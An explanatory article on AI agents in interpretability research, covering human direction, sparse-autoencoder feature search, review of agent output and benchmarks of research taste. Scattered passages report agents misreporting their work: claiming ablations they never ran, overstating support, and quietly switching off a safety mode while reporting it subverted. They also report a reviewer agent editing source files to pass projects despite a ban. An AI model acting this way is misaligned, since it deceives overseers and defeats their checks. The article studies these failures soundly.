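# Human direction as a limit on automated interpretability research

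## What do people keep when agents do interpretability research?

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by what happens inside it. The field exists because developers train large language models to predict text instead of writing their rules by hand, and the result is billions of unlabelled numbers. Researchers look for the parts of the network that correspond to some property of the text, then interfere with those parts and observe what changes.

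AI agents, AI systems that plan and run experiments with tools over many steps, now do a good deal of interpretability research. One proposal keeps a person as director, who chooses the questions, notices results that do not fit and decides when the project's assumptions have to change. In between, agents carry out short tasks, each graded separately by a fixed rule.

### Finding Portuguese

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten AI agents twenty similar problems about Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model from Google. One was to work out how the model represents the fact that a text is in Portuguese.

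For every token of text (a word or a piece of one), each layer of such a model computes a list of a few thousand numbers, the activations. Single activations are hard to read, because the same number tends to rise for several unrelated concepts. Directions, which are particular mixtures of activations, are often easier. A direction that corresponds to some property of the input or output is a feature. To find features, researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that they train to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

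h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here h is the list of activations, b is a constant, each d is the direction of one feature, and each z is the strength of that feature on that token. Training pushes the sum towards h while keeping nearly every z at zero. The dictionary in this project has 131,072 features for a single layer, so answering the question means searching through them. A hypothesis is a claim that one numbered feature is the Portuguese feature.

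The agent searches for features by writing texts. It can run up to 64 at a time through the model and get back the features that respond most strongly, or measure candidates it has already chosen. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, wrote a Portuguese sentence about going to the market to buy fruit, the same sentence in English and in Spanish, and an English sentence about Portugal. Feature 41424 reached 26.33 on the Portuguese, 1.80 on the Spanish and zero on both English texts. The other three texts were controls, since a feature for markets would have responded to the translations and a feature for Portugal as a topic would have responded to the sentence about Portugal.

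That is only a correlation. To test for cause, the experimenter uses steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the activations (h + αd, where α sets the strength) and letting the model continue writing. Given a prompt for a two-sentence introduction, the model replied in English without steering, but with feature 41424 added, its reply began "Olá! Eu sou o Gemma".

The reverse test, ablation, removes the part of the activations that lies along the feature's direction. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) ablated features they had found in a simpler way. They took 100 sentences in ten languages, including Portuguese, and computed each feature's average activation on one language minus its average on the other nine. Because the sentences are translations of each other, differences in meaning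 mostly cancel out, leaving differences in language. When they ablated a language's top two features, the model got much worse at predicting text in that language and only slightly worse in the others.

After results like these, a researcher has to revisit the hypothesis. Deng and colleagues suspected that the features responded to more than vocabulary, so they put French and Korean nouns at the end of Spanish sentences. The Spanish feature responded more strongly to the nouns there than when they stood alone, and the French and Korean features responded more weakly. The hypothesis "this feature detects Spanish words" had to change to something closer to "this feature tracks whether the passage is in Spanish".

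A feature is one part of a circuit, the full set of connected parts that produces some behaviour, such as continuing a Portuguese phrase in Portuguese. A standard tool for tracing circuits is activation patching, which replaces one activation with another to test what effect the change has on the output. An experimenter might run the model on a Portuguese sentence and on its English translation, copy the activations at one layer and token from the first run into the second, and see whether the continuation switches to Portuguese. If it does, those activations carry information about language that later layers use.

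### What the agents ran and what people kept

Agents can run nearly all of an interpretability experiment. Tan and colleagues' agents wrote the contrasting texts, compared candidates and decided when to stop, and an automatic evaluator then did the steering. People had already chosen the concept, the layer, the dictionary and what would count as success.

The definition of success can change which answer counts as better. For Portuguese, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a different feature from the benchmark's reference feature. It separated every Portuguese test sentence from every control, and it steered the model into Portuguese slightly better than the reference feature did (88.75 points against 85). But its average rank in the dictionary on Portuguese text was about 643rd, while the reference feature averaged 13th. The benchmark's rule therefore gave it only 4 points for prominence, on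 a scale where 100 means a tie with the reference feature. Overall it got 64 points against the reference feature's 95. It was not a worse answer for somebody who wants the model to write Portuguese, but it probably was for somebody who wants the model's main representation of Portuguese. The agent could not settle whether its answer was worse, because that depends on what the person wants the feature for.

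Besides choosing the question, the director keeps the job of noticing anomalies, which are results that are unexpected under the current hypothesis or framework. Agents can miss them. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote sensible controls but then submitted a feature that its own results had already refuted, since the feature responded more strongly to the English translation (4.50) than to the Portuguese original (3.81). Steering with the feature also produced no Portuguese.

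In a subtler case, Deng and colleagues found that ablating French features also damaged Spanish in some layers, while Japanese hardly changed. They followed this up and found that in six layers the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish.

That finding already strains the idea of one feature per language. This idea is part of the framework, the set of assumptions about a model's units and structure within which hypotheses make sense, and revising that framework is the director's remaining job. The results for English strain the idea further. *LangFIR* (2026), a later study of language features in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, repeated the ablation test, and removing the English features changed almost nothing in most layers, possibly because information about English is entangled with general concepts. If that is the reason, a feature for English alone may not exist. An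 agent assigned to find one would still have to submit something, because the task gives it no way to report that the question is badly posed. People do not always raise that problem either. Deng and colleagues observed that English often behaves differently from other languages and left it out of their later experiments, which was a reasonable way to finish the paper but left the oddest result unexamined.

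Researchers use the word "taste" for the skill behind such decisions. *Research Taste*, a short entry on the forum LessWrong, defines it as the intuition that leads researchers to productive lines of inquiry. A wider and more useful definition is skill at picking problems, designing experiments and drawing conclusions from their results. Experimental taste is the part of this skill that is still needed once somebody has chosen the problem. Thinking to include an English sentence about Portugal takes experimental taste, while deciding that a model's handling of languages deserves a month's work, and its handling of cats does not, takes skill at picking problems. An agent could be excellent at designing experiments and hopeless at deciding what to study, and a benchmark that supplies the concept in advance would not reveal this weakness.

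The person directing the research need not be an interpretability researcher. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez imagines a family doctor who asks a diagnostic model why it suspects iron deficiency and sees from the explanation that it relies on an assumption that is false for this patient. An agent turns her objection into a hypothesis about the model's internals, picks a tool (steering, patching or an edit to the weights), makes the correction and checks for side effects. The doctor supplies the question and spots the anomaly, but she can't revise the framework, because the appeal of the scheme is that she never has to learn how the model works. Whoever built the agent would have to revise it, if anyone did.

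### The safety reason

One reason to have human directors is that people may be better at directing research. The other reason is safety, which applies even if people are not better at it.

The Portuguese task has a sixty-minute limit and ends when the agent submits one feature number. Doing it well takes skill but no plan beyond the task. An agent that ran a whole research programme by itself would have to pursue a goal for weeks, set its own subgoals and work around obstacles. Those traits make a system dangerous if its goal is wrong. If people direct the programme, interpretability research doesn't require building such an agent.

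The idea predates today's agents. In 2019, Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that very capable AI could take the form of "comprehensive AI services", many systems that each perform tasks, develop further services where people want them, and work towards concrete human goals. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) applies this to research as well. His slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, define research and development as "a bunch of tasks to automate". He held that people could guide and monitor such work from outside its central loop without slowing it down, and that competition gives little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI systems.

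NicholasKees and janus (2023), in *Cyborgism*, were more worried. They wanted to speed up alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, but thought that training autonomous research assistants was the wrong way to do it. Language models of the time lost track of long documents, got stuck in loops and had no stable aims. Most developers saw these as flaws to fix, but NicholasKees and janus thought a dangerous agent would need the abilities the models lacked, and urged researchers not to add them. They wanted the model to supply many ideas, including very strange ones, and the person to supply all of the agency. Their main example was Loom, an interface that shows a model's possible continuations as a tree whose branches the user can prune or extend.

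The director-and-agents proposal is closer to Drexler's, because it uses agents freely but limits the task each one is given. It loses some of the protection that *Cyborgism* sought, since an agent given a short task may still be able to do longer ones. Tan and colleagues let their agents choose how much effort to spend, which queries to run and when to stop, and the agents were general-purpose models that other people use for other things. Most of what models lacked to act as autonomous agents is now in place. The split between director and agents still has more modest benefits, since it allows a check after every task and doesn't require interpretability researchers to push long-range autonomy any further.

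People may not keep even the job of directing. NicholasKees and janus pointed out that usefulness and agency tend to rise together. For example, an engineer can make a missile more accurate by aiming it better, but beyond some point only by letting it steer itself. They also expected that people would be continually tempted to record how humans direct these systems and then automate the directing. A pipeline with a human director produces such records daily. A large enough collection of bounded tasks might also behave like an agent, and Drexler himself listed the conditions for avoiding this among the topics that need further study.

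### A bottleneck, or guidance worth keeping

Keeping people in charge also takes time. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that once Claude produces code faster than people can check it, human review will become the bottleneck to AI development. *Agentic Auto-Research is Fuzz Testing* (2026) observes that agents already generate experiments faster than researchers can validate them, and proposes denser automatic feedback. Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026) built a multi-agent system meant to cut human steering "by orders of magnitude" between a stated hypothesis and a draft paper.

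*Human-Guided Agentic Research* (2026), a research agenda by an AI safety researcher, objects to Anthropic's sentence on the grounds that a reviewer arrives after the agent has made all the choices, and that anyone who describes people as a bottleneck has already half decided to remove them. The agenda separates destination-focused research from direction-focused research. Destination-focused research, such as finding the Portuguese feature, has an end state that somebody can test for. In direction-focused research, such as working out what is going on with English, a researcher follows something that "smells bad" without knowing where it leads. This second kind of research has no stopping rule, each answer raises new questions, and one early mistake that nobody catches can ruin all the work that builds on it. A person is most useful here while the work is still under way, at the points where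 someone has to choose what to pursue next.

The agenda proposes research on infrastructure that accurately records what agents did, interfaces that help a person understand those records, and working concepts for directing many agents at once. This research would include user studies, for instance on how many agents one researcher can direct. The evidence behind the agenda is anecdotal so far. The author asked Claude Code to find a way of subverting one of its own safety modes. Claude Code reported success, but the author discovered some turns later that it had just switched the mode off. The task was short, so keeping tasks short does not ensure that agents report honestly. An interpretability researcher replied that agents keep drifting back to the field's standard techniques and need redirecting to the project's own documentation about a quarter of the time. The researcher added that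 agents also turn single findings into general rules, which then spoil later work.

According to a footnote, the author tends to accept one of the agent's suggested next steps after an experiment instead of typing a new one. So a person who is nominally in charge of the research may not be directing it.

One commenter asked why any of this would matter once agents have taste and report faithfully, and added that departing from the assigned goal when something more important turns up can be the whole point of research. The author conceded that the case weakens if agents become as capable and well aligned as people, but doubted that this is near or that anyone could currently tell. Another commenter worried that oversight tuned to suppress every deviation would also filter out the anomalies from which new theories start.

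The two camps are closer than their vocabulary suggests. Abdelmoneum and colleagues say they do not aim to automate the forming of ideas, and the fuzz-testing proposal is limited to a research problem that somebody has declared. In both, people still choose the question, but there would be less human steering between question and result. The Kempner Institute's *Agentic AI in Research*, a Harvard handbook page, keeps the human researcher in that role, reviewing and steering between stages. Whether that steering is useful or wasteful depends on whether the findings are worse without it, which could be measured. If they are not, safety is the only remaining reason to keep it.

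How much steering people need to do also depends on the goal. Ambitious interpretability is the attempt to understand fully how a network works. For Portuguese, that would mean finding out how the model computes the feature, which later parts use it, and how all of that fits with everything else the model does. The goal of pragmatic interpretability is only partial understanding that is useful for a stated task. Such research could stop at feature 41424 if the feature reliably detects or switches the language. A stated task provides a test of success, so an agent can work towards it alone for quite a while. Full understanding has no such test, and researchers disagree about whether it is a sensible goal.

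## Which part of an interpretability project costs the most?

The answer depends on whether cost means skilled labour, calendar time or wasted work. Extra people or agents can't shorten the calendar time when each step needs the result of the step before. A project wastes work when somebody chooses a bad question or framework and everyone else builds on it.

People who disagree about the bottleneck in research are often measuring different things, such as labour and wasted work. In a typical interpretability project, testing hypotheses probably used to take the most labour, and checking results probably takes the most once agents can run the tests. Choosing the question takes few hours either way, but a bad choice can waste more work than a mistake at any other step.

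### An invented project

The following project and all its numbers are invented. A small team wants to find the feature that represents English in a language model. As part of their framework, they assume that every language has its own feature.

| Step | Hours of labour | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question and framework | 20 | 1 |
| Exploring the model | 80 | 4 |
| Testing hypotheses | 180 | 2 |
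| Checking the results | 60 | 1 |
| Writing up | 60 | 2 |
| Total | 400 | 10 |

Testing takes the most labour, but the team can divide the tests among several people and finish in two weeks. Exploring takes less than half as many hours of work but lasts four weeks, because the team can't choose the next experiment until it has the result of the previous one.

Choosing the question and framework takes 20 hours, or 5% of the total. How much work this choice wastes depends on how likely it is to be wrong and how much the team does before finding out:

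expected waste = (probability of a mistake) × (hours lost if it happens)

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the model has no separate English feature, and that the team would discover this only at the end. The team would then lose the 380 hours of work that came after the choice, so the expected loss is 0.3 × 380 = 114 hours. A bug in the test code might be more likely, say 50%, but the team would catch it during checking and lose perhaps 40 hours on reruns, for an expected loss of 20 hours.

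In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman uses the same percentage to argue that this part of research hardly matters for speed. The argument rests on Amdahl's law, the engineering principle that speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part took. If reading the literature and generating hypotheses take 5% of a project's timeline, doing them a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. This is correct about speed, but doing the step better has a much larger effect than doing it faster. If the invented team spent another 20 hours on its choice and this halved the chance of a mistake, the expected waste would fall by 57 hours.

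The wasted time in this example depends heavily on the team discovering its mistake late. If a quick test could reveal the mistake after 20 hours of exploring, the expected waste would be only 6 hours. A team can therefore limit waste either by choosing well or by detecting a bad choice early, and early detection is often easier.

A wrong hypothesis also does much less damage than a wrong question. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a study of how Claude writes rhyming couplets. The researchers set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead, but found that it represented candidate rhymes before it began the second line. Their hypothesis was wrong, but they wasted very little work because the question was good and the experiment could have supported either answer. The invented team's problem is worse because its framework can't express the true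 answer. A whole field can make this mistake, and the heavy investment in sparse autoencoders may be an example.

If agents did most of the 380 hours of work, a bad question would mainly waste computing time, and the director could try several questions instead of agonising over one. But somebody would still have to notice that a question was bad. A pipeline that must always submit a feature, as in *SAEScientist-Bench*, would give the invented team an "English feature" without warning them that their question was bad.

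### Where the time goes

Nobody seems to have published a time-use study of interpretability research, so the invented hours can't be compared with real ones. The available evidence is a general picture of how projects go, one figure for a particular task, and some data on scientists in other fields.

An interpretability project usually starts with a vague interest, such as what changes inside a model when its developer trains it to chat. The researcher then runs many small experiments without a clear hypothesis, largely to find out what to ask. For example, they may realise that it matters where in the network the model stores a summary of the user's request. After that, writing a precise hypothesis is often easy, which is one reason to doubt that hypotheses themselves are the scarce input.

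Researchers also get feedback on an experiment much sooner than on their choice of problem. An experiment on a small model can return a result within minutes, while it may take months to learn whether the problem was worth choosing. A researcher can run hundreds of experiments in the time it takes to learn from a few choices of problem, so skill at choosing problems develops slowly.

An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced which others while a model processed one prompt. In March 2025 Anthropic wrote that it took "a few hours of human effort" to understand the circuits it found with these graphs, even on prompts of only tens of words. People need this time to make sense of a circuit after the software has traced it. If a 50-word prompt took three hours and the time rose in proportion to length, a 5,000-word chain of reasoning would take 300 hours. It could take more,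 since a later word can depend on any earlier one. Even then, people wouldn't fully understand what the model did, because Anthropic's method captured only a fraction of the model's computation and some of what it showed may have been an artefact of the tools.

That is the best evidence that reading results can take a lot of human labour in interpretability, but it is old. Anthropic suggested at the time that AI might help people make sense of the circuits, and agents have improved a great deal since, so reading a graph may now take far less human time.

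*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study by OpenAI and university researchers, provides the closest thing to time-use data for scientists in general. It analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. When scientists were exploring directions, they often asked the model what to investigate, but when they were developing a specific question, they typically brought the question and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. They followed up on the output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the task needed more expertise.

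This suggests that the scientists made most of the narrower choices themselves and spent real effort on checking. Message counts don't measure how much effort, because a scientist can send one message and then spend an afternoon testing the reply, and the data doesn't include work done without ChatGPT.

### Reviewing what agents produce

In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about early work, Chenhao Tan (2025) argued that the bottleneck had shifted from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting what they produced. Tan called interpretability a "dream problem" for research agents because most experiments need only a model and some computing power, and researchers can test many of the claims directly by ablation. A general-purpose agent such as Claude Code would already look for a circuit if asked.

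An agent's report might be false. Some agents claimed to have run ablation studies that did not appear in their code. Another "validated" a circuit by checking whether each component was on a list, which doesn't test whether the component does anything. A person who read only the reports would have missed both problems.

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), which Tan co-wrote, presents MechEvalAgent, a group of reviewing agents built to deal with this. The agents examine a project's plan, code, data and report, run the code, and answer a checklist of pass-or-fail questions about coherence, reproducibility and generalisation.

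To assess coherence, MechEvalAgent checks whether the code carried out the plan and whether the results support the conclusions. One research agent had studied how a model works out which person in a sentence receives something. The agent wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although the circuit it had found retained −4.2% of the model's performance, which means that the circuit on its own slightly favoured the wrong name.

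To assess reproducibility, one agent reruns the code and repeats the experiment without seeing the report, so that it can't copy the expected numbers. Another then compares the new results with the original ones. In a project on how a model predicts acronyms, the research agent reported a correlation of 0.66, but the rerun gave 0.72. The research agent had measured it on only the first 20 examples without saying so, and the human reviewer found nothing wrong. The new number was better, but the original did not come from the experiment the report described.

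Generalisation is harder to assess. An agent reads the project and tries the finding on another model or on new data, or tries the method on a related task. If the researchers discovered how something works, their explanation should predict what happens in the new case. MechEvalAgent sometimes ran only a shallow test, such as checking whether the early layers of another model play the same general role, and the human reviewers thought this was not enough.

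Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent on 30 projects. Agents had produced 20 of them, ten by replicating published work and ten by pursuing open-ended questions. The other ten were code repositories by human researchers. Three of the paper's authors reviewed the projects with the same checklists. They needed 2.2 hours per project on average, and often more than 3.35 hours for a human-written repository. MechEvalAgent usually took under 30 minutes for an agent's project and about an hour for a human's. It caught 67 of the 87 failures that the reviewers found. It also reported 51 others, mostly in reproducibility and generalisation, which take people longest to check.

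MechEvalAgent agreed with the human reviewers on more than 80% of judgements when it could run the code, but on about 45% when it could only read the report or the code.

These numbers are encouraging but uncertain. The reviewers were judging a system they had built, and only one person reviewed each project, so it is unknown how often two people would have agreed. MechEvalAgent ran three times on each project and a failure in any run counted, but people rated the quality of only one run, so some of the 51 extra failures may never have been confirmed by a person. Others reflect different readings of the checklist, such as whether repeated blocks of code count as redundant. Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but many of these failures were missing packages or errors that the agent fixed a step later.

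An automated reviewer also needs to be checked. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's source files to justify passing it, even though its instructions forbade this, and Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access to the files. Tan had already conceded that nobody knew how to evaluate an automated evaluator.

Review may be the bottleneck, because it takes hours and the results are bad enough that somebody has to do it. If agents did all the exploring, testing and writing in the invented project, people would still have 80 hours of work, 60 of them spent checking. But Bai and colleagues didn't measure how long people took to choose the questions, so their study can't show that review takes more time than direction. Their system also suggests that much of the review bottleneck is temporary, because agents can run code and compare numbers.

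Bai and colleagues expect human reviewers to go on judging novelty, contribution and framing. The 20 failures that only people caught mostly involved interpretation and scope. In a project on multilingual instructions, for instance, a person noticed that a score supposedly covering the whole task came from translation alone. Judging whether a finding matters is much like judging whether the question was worth asking, but it happens after the work is done. A careful search for an English feature could pass every coherence and reproducibility check and still be pointless. Part of the apparent shortage of reviewers is therefore a lack of direction at the start of projects.

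### Too many hypotheses or too few good ones

The best-known evidence against a shortage of hypotheses comes from outside interpretability. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, combined records of how people use Google's Gemini models with a survey of scientists. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week by using AI. Codreanu and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was moving to physical experiments and validation.

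Of the survey's 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, 41% reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved downstream, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu. Nearly half of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based partly on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, also treats the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

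The survey didn't measure whether the hypotheses were any good, so even if untested hypotheses are piling up, good ones could still be scarce. Codreanu suspected that many were worth considering, but that is a fairly low bar, since a scientist can have many plausible ideas without having one that deserves the next six months.

Interpretability is an extreme case of this. In the Portuguese task, anybody can write down 131,072 hypotheses, one for each feature in the dictionary, and nearly all of them are worthless. The researcher lacks a good reason to test one before the others, or to think the search is worth doing at all.

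The physical part of the bottleneck mostly doesn't apply to interpretability. Nearly a quarter of the surveyed scientists said that physical experiments or data collection held them back, and the share was closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering. Codreanu told Gamble that computational fields can go from hypothesis to test without leaving the computer, though they still need computing power and good data and benchmarks. Computing power can matter a good deal in interpretability. Looking up features in an existing dictionary takes little of it, but training a new dictionary for a large model takes much more, and Tan said that research agents will have to deal with the problem of allocating such resources.

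The failures that MechEvalAgent found show that automated research still needs verification. The backlog would probably shift from untested hypotheses to unchecked results, because agents can test a queue of hypotheses overnight. *Agentic Auto-Research is Fuzz Testing* describes roughly that situation.

Most respondents to the survey said that AI was broadening research agendas, but about half said that it encouraged safer projects in their own work. These are self-reports, and interpretability researchers may differ. Still, the shift to safer projects fits the interpretability researcher's complaint that agents keep drifting back to the field's standard techniques. If experiments that are easier to run draw people towards questions that existing tools can already answer, a pipeline could need less labour per finding and still waste more of its work.

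## Can AI systems choose questions worth asking?

So far, AI systems can't reliably choose questions worth asking, though this depends on what counts as a good question. In tests of whether AI models prefer the same research proposals as experienced people do, most models do about as well as chance. But models trained on past results can often predict which of two methods will score higher on a benchmark, and in one small comparison such a model beat the experts.

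No test seems to measure whether a question will turn out to have been worth the time, which is what a director needs to know. Existing tests use substitutes, such as experts' preferences, later publications or measured results, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Agreeing with experienced researchers

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is the most direct test, a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. For each pair, the model has to predict which proposal an experienced researcher preferred.

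The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals. Baig and colleagues gave it human-written proposals from Anthropic's fellowship programme, asked it what questions might have led to them, and added some questions of their own. The model then drafted 80 proposals per question, and several rounds of filtering left three for each of 45 questions. The filtering favoured drafts that resembled the human-written proposals, so human judgement had already shaped the options. One proposal was to measure whether an AI system gets better at attacking the software that monitors it after seeing that software's side effects, such as delays.

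Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (the level of a full-time alignment researcher). A 3 meant the sort of idea a research fellow might pitch over lunch. About half of the scores were 3 or higher, but only 2% were 5.

Given two proposals, two researchers preferred the same one only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues used the transcripts to attribute 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Another 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently, and 17% from somebody misreading the proposal.

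To find out whether discussion helped, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with the two people who had discussed the same question in the other pair. Agreement rose from 59% to 68% when the first researcher was strongly confident, but fell from 53% to 49% across all judgements. Discussion seems to have helped people work out which of their opinions deserved confidence, but it probably didn't improve everyone's judgement.

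The benchmark therefore contains only the clearest cases. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals if one researcher felt strongly confident about both after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. They used each proposal in at most ten pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with the labels 77% of the time, or about 70% if the four most common proposals are excluded. A more standard measure of agreement gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs.

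The best of the 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. Kimi K3 scored 59%, Claude Opus 5 51%, GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%. Each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the order means little. Only Fable 5 did clearly better than chance, and the margin was narrow. GPT-6 Astra and other models released in September came out too late for the test.

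Some of this failure looks fixable. Fable 5 scored only 48% when it reasoned briefly, but 60% when it reasoned for as long as it could. Everyone was told not to judge proposals by how well they answered the question, but the models often did so anyway when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 got 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as its overall score, it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but this looks more like a habit of following instructions than a lack of judgement.

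Showing a model examples of the researchers' earlier judgements helped in some cases, and Kimi K3 reached 66% that way. But their explanations suggest that the models often just learned which techniques a particular researcher liked. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so a model could improve its score a good deal by learning that person's preferences.

*TIGER* (2026) describes a system meant to learn individual preferences. Its designers collected ratings of ideas from two PhD researchers and three language models, trained a separate scoring model on each rater's ratings, and used each scoring model to train an idea generator for that rater. A director might well want such a generator, although it would also learn the director's blind spots.

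TASTE doesn't cover interpretability directly. The human proposals behind it were about controlling untrusted models, building deliberately misaligned ones to study, and supervising systems more capable than people. Models might be better or worse at ranking interpretability proposals than at ranking these.

### Matching what a field does next

Another approach is to compare models' proposals with what researchers go on to publish. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025, had them propose projects, and compared more than 90,000 proposals from six models with the papers people in those areas published in 2026.

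Zhong and colleagues measured overlap in two ways. For citations, they divided the number of references a proposal and a paper shared by the number that appeared in either, and matched each document with its closest counterpart. For ideas, a language model summarised each document's problem, motivation, approach and plan, and a second model checked which of these matched. Human papers rarely match each other closely either, so they scored the models relative to how well the 2026 papers matched one another. On average, the models reached about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas.

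Zhong and colleagues conclude that models are better at finding the directions a field will take than at turning them into concrete approaches, but the agents seem weak at choosing directions unaided. The proposals matched human papers much more often on problems than on approaches, but human papers also match each other more often on problems. The agents that covered a field's topics well had mostly received a topic from the experimenters. When agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose freely in the area of automated research, they worked on 36 distinct tasks, compared with 200 in the same number of human papers. With assigned topics, they covered 125.

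How often a model's proposals match human ideas is also a poor guide to their quality. Meta's Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, but reviewers who didn't know who had written the proposals gave its work by far the lowest ratings (22.5 out of 100, against 49.5 for the human papers). DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched few human ideas and got 46.9. Matching was still somewhat related to quality, since reviewers gave proposals with a human counterpart 54 points for expected success and those without one 47. Human papers got 71.

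The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. Researchers who published in the summer of 2026 had probably read that spring's papers and changed their approach after seeing early results, while each agent had 20 steps and ran no experiments. Also, none of the six models was among the strongest available.

This measure favors proposals that match what other researchers publish, which is the bigger problem for a director. An agent's proposal to find out why English behaves differently from other languages inside a model would have scored close to zero on ideas if nobody else had published on the question that year, however good the proposal was.

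Journals' decisions are a more selective record than publication alone. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) reports on models fine-tuned (trained further) on publication records in eight disciplines. In psychology, the fine-tuned model reached 85.5% accuracy, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got 33.5% and GPT-5.5 got 29.5%, which was near chance. Fine-tuned models also beat experienced human gatekeepers, but that comparison did not include psychology, where the models did best. *FirstPass* (2026) extends the idea to the natural sciences, using the full exchange between authors and reviewers at one journal as training data and the editors' decisions as the correct answers.

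These results show that publication records contain a lot of information that general models don't use by default. But a model trained this way learns what journals accept, including their fashions and mistakes. That would help an author more than it would help somebody deciding what a field has overlooked.

### Choosing among their own ideas

A pipeline without human direction would have to rank its own ideas. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, an agent proposed five small experiments, set a threshold each result had to pass, forecast whether it would, and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were. Each model did this once as a single agent and once as a team. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including the ones ranked last, and three AI models judged the results.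 Running the low-ranked experiments is the best part of this design, because it shows what the agents would have missed by skipping them.

The judges considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those went beyond the original paper in a way few researchers would think of, and about 5% of all the experiments opened a new direction. For one paper, the four larger models wrote down the same check first in all eight of their runs.

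An agent's top choice was the judges' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. This may not reflect taste, because the experiment the agent had written down first did about as well (a difference of three points, 95% confidence interval −8 to 15). The agents tended to write down the obvious experiments first and then rank them in roughly that order.

The agent's forecasts were more accurate than a baseline that gave every experiment the average chance of passing (a mean squared error of 0.192 against 0.240). But a fresh copy of the same model forecast about as well after reading only the paper and the five descriptions, so the agent gained no measurable advantage from reading the code and searching the literature.

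The judges were AI models that also tended to favour obvious experiments, so these results don't show whether a good human researcher would have chosen better.

Choosing well also means rejecting ideas that can't work. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and left out the results. It then tested 12 models on whether each planned experiment could properly test its hypothesis. On average, the models approved 74% of the proposals that the conference's reviewers had marked as unsound.

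Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong. Wrong approvals fell to about 20%, but the models approved only 36% of the sound proposals, down from 92%. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal. The models got no better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. Their accuracy, averaged over the two kinds, was 59% with the first instructions and 58% with the stricter ones.

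The conference's reviewers had seen the results, so some of their low marks may reflect problems that weren't visible in the plan. But machine-learning researchers also judged 327 of the proposals without seeing results, and the models still approved 65% of the ones these researchers considered unsound.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports a more encouraging result. Anthropic took 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had started down an unproductive path, showed various Claude models the session up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It favored Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. By April 2026, it favored Claude Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

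These were all moments when the researcher had chosen badly. According to a footnote, the models won only about 20% of the time on a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong. Assuming every moment is one type or the other, Mythos Preview would beat the researchers overall only if they chose badly more than about two-thirds of the time.

The test also starts after somebody has chosen the problem, so it measures experimental taste. TasteVal, a benchmark with fixed tasks, measures the same thing. Anthropic wrote that a large gap remained between Claude and people in choosing problems.

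### Predicting what will work

Models do much better at predicting which of two methods will win on a benchmark. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods with the same goal from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. They counted the method that won on more benchmarks as the better one. GPT-4.1 picked the better method only about 52% of the time, even when it could read related papers. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, it picked correctly in 77% of 1,585 new pairs.

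Wen and colleagues also compared the system with experts on 45 pairs about language processing. The system got 64% right, and the majority vote of five experts got 49%. The difference was only seven pairs, and the experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, so the result is not enough to conclude that the system has better judgement in general. Still, the experts had relevant backgrounds and most had published on the topic, yet they did no better than chance.

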